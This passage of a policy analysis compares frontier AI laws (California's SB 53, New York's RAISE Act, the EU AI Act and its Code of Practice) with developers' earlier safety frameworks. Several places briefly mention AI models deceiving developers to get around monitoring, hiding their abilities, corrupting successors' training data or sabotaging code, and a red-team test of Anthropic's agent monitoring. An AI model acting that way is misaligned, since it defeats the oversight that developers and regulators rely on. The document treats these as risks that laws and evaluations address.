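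### The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

The EU's delays look more like a change of priorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems such as software that helps decide whom to hire or admit to a school. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for these stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

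The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission therefore gained its power to fine frontier developers on 2 August, the date when the high-risk rules were originally due to apply to employers and software companies.

The delay had largely administrative causes. According to the amending regulation, the technical standards and the national authorities that would oversee the rules were both behind schedule. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that only eight member states had told the Commission about their official contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The rules for general-purpose models depend much less on national governments, because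 the Commission's AI Office enforces them centrally. They also apply to few developers, whereas thousands of organisations may sell or use high-risk systems.

On the ratification view, frontier rules may have gone ahead because they were easier to put into effect, since the companies already had much of what they needed. The EU had a code of practice for these companies by 2025, while it was still waiting for standards on high-risk systems. But central enforcement could also explain this timetable, so we can't tell from the delay whether it mattered more than the companies' readiness.

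The EU postponed its broadest rules on present harms but added narrower ones, much as the US states did. The same amendment banned AI systems for making realistic intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, also cover systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. Since August, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and organisations have had to disclose deepfakes. Companies whose systems were already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, as 高 explains.

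### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Federal *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law, could still weaken the US state laws. In 2025, the Senate rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. On 11 December that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order could not itself repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

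In March 2026, the White House then asked Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no such power. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over Colorado's law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled. So far the federal campaign has done more visible damage to Colorado's law, which addresses present harm, than to the laws on catastrophic risk.

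Meanwhile the administration became more worried about catastrophic risk. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. The White House then ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models for such abilities before release. On 12 June the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its related Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

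For 18 days, the federal government judged a frontier model too dangerous for general use. The ratification view does not predict this, since officials did much more than hold a company to its own policy. But they used powers designed for other purposes. The episode shows that a government can override a developer's judgement in an emergency, but gives little idea of the standard it would apply routinely.

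Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to write a permanent system. Their June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock notes that the draft copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. Practices that began in companies had thus been written into a state law and then a federal draft, although the draft also would have let federal officials set minimum standards for companies' documents.

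The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive duties on developers over frontier catastrophic risks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. It would also create a formal emergency power to restrict a model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and prohibit any other federal restriction on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would leave less room for improvised measures like those of June.

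Congress has not passed any of this. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 AI bills approved by House committees had reached a full House vote. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Democrats will control the House from January 2027. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the main attempts to override state laws had come through executive action rather than statute.

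A federal floor would let states keep adding requirements, as Illinois did with audits. If federal law instead barred new state duties, any advance beyond current practice would depend on Congress or a federal agency.

### What the dates cannot show

The dates don't show whether developers wrote their first policies because they expected laws. By September 2023, the European Parliament had proposed duties for general-purpose models. A company might have published a policy to prepare for those duties or to give legislators a milder example to follow.

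Promises arranged by governments make it even harder to say who led. Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Frameworks published to meet that deadline were voluntary, but governments had asked for them.

The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 offers a rough test of whether expected regulation drove companies' policies. If fear of federal rules had been the main motive, companies should have lost interest in safety frameworks after the revocation, but they published or updated 12 that year. They still had other reasons to expect regulation or to satisfy governments, since the Seoul deadline fell a month later, the EU duties applied that August, and California was considering SB 53. The test can therefore rule out only fear of federal rules as the main motive, not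 expected regulation in general.

Developers and legislators may also both have been reacting to the models' growing abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Developers run such tests before anyone outside has used the model, so they would tend to act first even if governments were equally concerned and equally quick to respond. Part of the lag would then be only the time it takes for developers' knowledge to reach legislators. Trahan, for example, says that Mythos prompted her to support a federal bill, and she learned of its abilities from Anthropic's announcement. Publication dates can't show how much developers were thinking about future laws when they wrote their first policies, but internal company records from 2023 could.

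## What the enacted rules require beside what developers already did

The wording of the new rules is better evidence than their dates, because each duty can be compared with what companies did before it applied. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models before SB 53 required them to, but they did not regularly tell the state about dangerous incidents or the risks of models in internal use, which the law also requires. The EU Code of Practice is stricter than SB 53 on most of the subjects that both cover, but it requires less public disclosure.

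### What companies had promised before the laws applied

The best measure of earlier practice comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

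Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have scored 54% overall, three times the median of 18%.

Governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them, had the most room for improvement. Combining the best practices would give a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies can borrow much of their governance from banks and nuclear operators. On analysing risks and judging whether they are acceptable, even the combined practices would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for AI.

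The criteria come from industries with decades of experience, so a low score doesn't mean a company did nothing. The scores may also reflect some early preparation for the laws. The scored version of Anthropic's policy dates from May 2025, when the EU AI Act had passed and California was considering SB 53.

### SB 53, duty by duty

In the table, "common practice" means most leading developers already did something similar. "Extension" means some did, or they did it in a weaker form. "New" means hardly any did it regularly.

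| Duty in SB 53 | Compared with earlier practice | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Common practice | The company must follow it, review it every year and explain material changes within 30 days. |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | Common practice | The report must appear no later than the model. |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | New | A state office receives and reviews the reports. |
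| Summarise risks from internal use | New | The state receives confidential summaries, normally every three months. |
| Protect whistleblowers | Extension | Employees can go to court, and can warn of dangers that break no law. |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | New | Broken promises, false statements and missing reports can all lead to a penalty. |

The first row of the table supports the legislature's finding, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. Anthropic went further when it endorsed the bill, writing that the requirements as a whole "would formalize practices" already in use.

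Anthropic's examples were its own safety framework and its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and limitations. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. But companies publish both kinds of document, and Anthropic gave no example of a company that regularly reported incidents or internal risks to a government, so its statement is good evidence for only part of the law. Anthropic also had the highest-scoring framework of the twelve companies, so it probably had less to change than most.

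#### Frameworks and transparency reports

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, protections, the use of outside assessors, security against model theft and incident response. Few companies had covered all of this well. xAI and Naver scored 0% on describing their security measures, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

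Some companies therefore had to write new sections, but they did not necessarily need new safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, explains that developers must disclose "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, even a thin document might comply. Anthropic's documents also suggest that the legal minimum is low. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, the company published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" separate from its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two.

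The duty is more demanding for companies that had no framework. When the researchers made their assessment, six companies that had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. Any of these companies that crosses SB 53's thresholds for computation and revenue has to write a framework from scratch.

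Transparency reports come in two sizes. Every frontier developer must publish seven basic items:

- its website;
- a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any restrictions on its use.

Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. A system card with this information is enough.

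The Assembly committee noted that developers' existing cards varied widely in detail, which could give the false impression that some models were safer than others. SB 53 standardises the headings but not how much detail developers must give under them. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports, so legislators evidently knew that they were setting the minimum below the best existing work. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic argued that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and protections than the bill requires.

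#### Incidents and internal use

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

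A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Before SB 53, companies mostly decided for themselves whom to tell. Anthropic and G42 had made firm promises to share particular kinds of safety information with governments and other companies, and scored 90% on this criterion. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. xAI's policy of August 2025, for example, said only that the company "may notify" law enforcement. SB 53 therefore made a real change by setting a deadline and naming a recipient. But it covers few events in which nobody has been hurt. For instance, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if no one is injured.

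The summaries of risk from internal use address a gap in the transparency reports, which cover only released models. Developers also use unreleased models for their own research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that such a model, if misaligned or compromised, could corrupt the training data of its successors or insert weaknesses into the developer's code.

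The same researchers collected companies' voluntary disclosures, which are piecemeal. OpenAI revealed that its researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic reported that its staff became about four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model. No standard format exists for these disclosures.

SB 53 newly requires developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes. The developer largely decides how much the summary reveals. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking which tasks the models perform, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A company could leave all of this out and still send a summary every three months.

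#### Whistleblowers and penalties

California already protected employees who reported violations of the law. SB 53 extends that protection to warnings about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the company punished them partly for a warning, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning.

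Some frameworks already contained part of the new whistleblower protection. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on encouraging staff to speak up, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25%, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to refrain from retaliation. Most of the others scored 10% or less. The new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the older law, which covers reports of violations but not of dangers that break no law.

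The penalties are new, since a developer that broke its own policy previously risked mainly embarrassment. The maximum of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Several violations could cost much more, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

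SB 53 requires no technical protection or safety test that leading developers were not already using, so its safeguard requirements fit the ratification view well. But the law also changes whom companies must inform and what happens if they break their commitments. Describing the whole law as "formalizing existing practice" leaves out the duties that give the state information it did not have before.

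### The safety and security chapter of the EU Code

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail about how to do this, but the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) confirms that this way is adequate. Developers may choose another, but they must still meet the Act's requirements.

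Seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study signed the chapter, including xAI, which did not sign the Code's other two chapters. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). The Commission can now request information, obtain access to models, order recalls and impose fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

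The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting still expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

#### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that signatories must always assess:

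- *Weapons:* the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation:* the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

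This extends earlier practice. Most companies monitored two to four areas of risk, but only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four, if automated AI research counts as a form of loss of control. Cohere had explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear risks and risks from autonomous models because it considered research on them immature. Signatories to the Code can no longer leave out a risk for that reason. SB 53 doesn't require developers to cover manipulation, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it.

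The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond these four and to test their models in an open-ended way for unexpected behaviour. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, so this commitment was new for the industry, although the idea was older. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had promised a team effort to identify new categories of risk, but OpenAI had dropped that promise from the version that the researchers scored, before the Code made the search a requirement.

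#### Risk modelling

Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a model could lead to harm. Meta's framework, for instance, described a scenario in which AI carries out an entire attack on a well-protected company network, from breaking in to stealing the company's most valuable data. It also named the abilities a model would need for this. xAI set out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon.

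Meta scored 41% on risk modelling and xAI 31%. The other companies scored between 4% and 29%, and none published estimates of how probable and how severe its scenarios were. The Code requires scenarios, a model of each risk and an estimate of both probability and severity. This substantially extends what developers already did, but signatories can give the estimates in words, because the Code accepts risk scores such as "moderate" and "critical".

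#### Model reports

Before a company puts a model on the EU market, it must normally send the AI Office a report. The report extends the system card in two ways, because it contains more and because a regulator receives it almost entirely without redactions. It must include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test;
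- the protections in place and their limitations;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random examples let officials judge a test for themselves. For example, a company might report that its model failed 90% of a set of biology questions, and the examples could show that the model had refused to answer rather than been unable to. The company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them.

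#### Changelogs

The Code requires a company to record how and why it changes its framework or a model report, with a version number and date, which a careful company would do anyway. Anthropic gave extensive reasons for a major revision of its framework in 2026. But Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind, two of the largest developers, had changed their frameworks in 2025 in ways that made some commitments weaker or vaguer, without clear justification.

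California's SB 53 similarly requires a large developer to publish its changed framework and the reason for any material change, while the Code requires developers to give the AI Office the full version.

#### Outside testers, incidents and security

The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searches and can't find anyone suitable. Most companies' frameworks either made outside testing optional or didn't mention it. No company had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The Code requires companies to let evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to existing confidentiality duties. This is among the clearest cases where the Code goes beyond what companies had put in writing.

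The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also new, and mostly shorter than those in California's SB 53. A company has two days to report an incident if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt. A developer would apparently also have to report that its chatbot contributed to the death of one user, which SB 53 generally does not require unless the developer had lost control of the model.

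On security, the Code comes closer to setting a fixed minimum. Each company sets its own goal, but the goal must include protection against a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. Developers' earlier practice varied widely. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages of detailed security measures, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

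However, the Code lets a company treat a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 as a "safe reference model", as long as the company knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a newer model is no more capable than the reference model and raises no different dangers, the company can skip outside evaluation and doesn't have to publish a summary. The Code therefore treats much of what companies had already released as a baseline and focuses on models that go beyond it.

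### CSET's judgement that the Code goes far beyond practice

In July 2025, the month the Code appeared, CSET concluded that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". Two months later, Anthropic wrote nearly the opposite about SB 53.

One review cited by CSET found that almost no company defined how much risk was acceptable, so each could decide that just before releasing a model. Another found that fewer than half of the companies it covered reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Code requires companies to set measurable levels of risk in advance. Companies still choose the levels, but CSET argued that setting them early would make it harder to relax standards just before a release.

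The SaferAI scores mostly support this judgement. They show wide gaps on subjects that the Code covers in detail, such as risk modelling, outside evaluation and the search for unknown risks. However, they only roughly measure how far companies are from meeting the Code. The 65 criteria resemble some of its provisions, but the researchers did not match them one by one, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company met 18% of the Code.

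CSET also assessed the Code before anyone had to follow it. Much of the Code depends on what counts as "appropriate", and companies will often be the first to decide that. If the AI Office accepts short scenarios and one-word estimates of risk, the Code will require much less than CSET expected.

The Code often requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. If one company invents a better way to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities, other signatories may have to use a method at least as good. This makes the Code more demanding than a list of what companies did in 2025, and its standard keeps rising without an amendment. But developers do much of the research that raises the standard, so they would keep leading in inventing safeguards even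 as the law obliged their competitors to catch up.

CSET's one serious criticism was that outsiders will find it hard to check whether the Code has raised standards. Companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's approach is almost the reverse. A large developer must publish its whole framework, apart from justified redactions, but the state receives no detailed case for why a model is safe.

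### How a law can copy a practice and still demand more

Anthropic's and CSET's claims may be compatible, because they were writing about different rules and compared them with different companies. Anthropic was referring to what it and other leading developers did, while CSET was referring to the industry as a whole.

A law can take every requirement from existing practice and still require every company to change, if no company already does everything on the list. In the study, only G42 had a dedicated risk committee of senior managers, only Anthropic clearly described an executive role in charge of its safety policy, and NVIDIA stood out for promising safety drills. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, while the best practices from all the companies together would score 54%. A law could therefore have required large improvements even from Anthropic without going beyond what some company had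 already put in writing.

A law can also demand more by requiring a practice that developers had left optional. Many frameworks promised outside testing or a pause in development only "as appropriate" or in similar terms. Once the practice is mandatory, a company can no longer skip it when a competitor is about to release a better model. The Code makes outside evaluation mandatory. SB 53 mostly leaves companies the choice, because it holds them only to the wording of their own frameworks.

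The same rule can require little change at one company and a great deal at another. Mistral AI signed the Code although it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. If it develops a model that falls under the systemic-risk rules, it has to create a process that Anthropic has had since 2023.

Apart from its reporting duties, SB 53 is close to what the ratification view predicts. The Code's requirements for what companies must examine and show to a regulator are closer to the temporary-phase view, although companies still write their own risk acceptance criteria.

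### Why a written commitment is not proof of conduct

These comparisons rest on documents, and companies don't always do what they write. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its tests, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Someone who read only the framework would have counted publication as existing practice at xAI. A legal duty to publish would require a company like that to do something it had promised but not done.

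The SaferAI scores could just as easily understate what companies do. Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because they scored only frameworks and couldn't tell whether the company still did it. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which counted a broader range of safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. If companies commonly do more than they promise, the SaferAI scores make the laws look more demanding than they are.

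The 54% figure needs particular caution because, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers regard as the leaders in model ability. These companies may have found good practices that the leaders could copy. But they may also have found it easy to make ambitious promises because their models are not yet dangerous enough to test those promises.

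The scores also don't measure whether a practice works. A company gets credit for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, and for hiring outside auditors even if they lack the necessary skill.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their promises and forbids large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance. Checking whether companies keep their promises requires looking beyond their documents. Charnock and colleagues describe one such check, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. He discovered several previously unknown weaknesses that he could not have found by reading Anthropic's framework.

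## What was cut from the bills before they became law

California and New York both considered stricter rules on frontier models than the ones they enacted. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and legislators cut back its successor, SB 53, in the month it became law. New York's legislature passed a strict version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor agreed to sign it only if legislators rewrote it. The ratification view is better supported if lawmakers mostly cut duties that went beyond existing practice and kept those that matched it.

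### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

As first written, SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), relied on a duty of reasonable care instead. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to:

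- be able to shut down a model completely, including its training and any copies they controlled;
- protect it against theft and misuse, even by sophisticated attackers;
- take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon;
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

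SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have let a court decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough. The court would have considered how the company's safety protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. The bill would therefore have used industry practice as a standard, much as US judges came to use employers' grievance procedures. But this comparison was only one of several factors, so a company could have matched its competitors and still lost in court.

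If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The Attorney General could also have sued for damages. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

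In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. Yet he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

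His complaint about evidence fits what happened next better than his objection about size. SB 53 makes companies disclose their tests and incidents, which gives the state evidence without first requiring it to decide how safe a model must be. The objection about size can't explain the outcome, because SB 53 also has a computation threshold and reserves its main duties for large companies, so most of it doesn't apply to small developers of dangerous models.

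### The working group and the late changes to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Its leaders later summed up this approach as "trust but verify" in a statement included in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).

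SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. It never included SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing dangerous models, and legislators narrowed it further in amendments dated 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it. The table compares the three stages.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
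| Complete shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No duty | No duty |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Ban on release | No ban | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The Attorney General | Only the legislature, with advice from a state department |
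| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who raise concerns | Protected | Protected | Not protected |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that the September amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence that opponents influenced the text. The amendments raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also removed from public view companies' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally, so that only the state receives summaries.

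Another change replaced "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks" and simplified what companies had to disclose. SB 1047 required a protocol to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if the company carried them out. SB 53 only requires a framework to describe the company's approach, even if that approach is weak.

An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Removing that power makes the law slower to adapt. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, the legislature has to pass another bill to cover them. The cut works against Newsom's request for rules that keep pace with the technology.

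The working group's advice doesn't account for all of the cuts either. The committee notes that the deleted audits matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The group had also warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small developer can build an influential and risky model. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Legislators kept such a threshold and made it five times higher.

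### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act lost two major provisions before New York's legislature first passed it. Its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, introduced it with a memo that called for a safety plan, an outside review of the plan, protection for employees who flag risks, and disclosure of major incidents. Legislators removed the outside review and the employee protections by amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office thought existing labour law already covered most of what the employee protections were for. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), attributes both losses to the governor's later changes, but the text that passed in June 2025 contains neither provision.

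That text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was still much stricter than SB 53. It required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and stated that they "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

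Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of it with a second bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026. New York governors often negotiate such changes, called "chapter amendments".

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Ban on deployment | No ban | No ban |
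| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training computation | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if computation cost more than $5 million | Not covered separately | Not covered separately |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
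| Special protection for whistleblowers | None | None | Yes |
| Statements of ownership and fees | None | Required | None |

The second bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removed the ban on deploying dangerous models. It repeals the whole of the earlier article, and the replacement contains no equivalent ban and no general duty to have appropriate safeguards. The earlier text also let the Attorney General ask a court for an order against a company, which could have stopped a release. The new section on violations mentions only financial penalties. The law can still bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York for failing to file a statement of its ownership and contacts or to pay its share of the regulator's costs, but not because the model is dangerous.

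S. 8828 also repeats SB 53's finding that safety frameworks were already an industry best practice. So New York gave the same justification for its law as California, as we would expect if the ratification view were right.

However, New York added to what it adopted from California's law. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while California asks how it "approaches" them. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office is funded by large developers and can make rules, a power California's agencies lack. These additions give the state more information and more staff to use it.

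### Who asked for the changes

In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet welcomed the September amendments to SB 53 but still opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further. They wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They called the quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary, objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry, and considered a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error. They also asked for more flexibility on the 15-day reporting deadline and at least 60 days to correct violations.

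SB 53 as enacted kept the summaries, the whistleblower rules, the deadline and the $1 million maximum. OpenAI and Meta were among the bill's most vocal opponents, according to Industry Insider, and OpenAI warned Newsom in a letter that the bill would create duplicative requirements. Newsom signed the bill, but opponents had some success in weakening it first.

Anthropic, the most prominent developer in favour of regulation, supported SB 53 but agreed with the opponents in welcoming the loss of SB 1047's stricter duties. In its letter, it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047. The safety groups that sponsored SB 53, including Encode and Secure AI Project, had backed a bill that included audits until September.

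New York's governor initially offered to replace the entire RAISE Act with SB 53's wording, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had backed a group that spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state. The firm also funded Leading the Future, a political committee whose other funders included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee ran an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress, and called his bill part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American progress.

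One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the committee had "scared" Hochul, but offered no direct evidence of her motives. Her spokesperson denied that campaign donations affect her decisions. Supporters of the bill also had access to her, and Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. Lapowsky's sources said the proposal went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked for, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. After Hochul signed the law, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with SB 53 as a way to reduce "patchwork policy".

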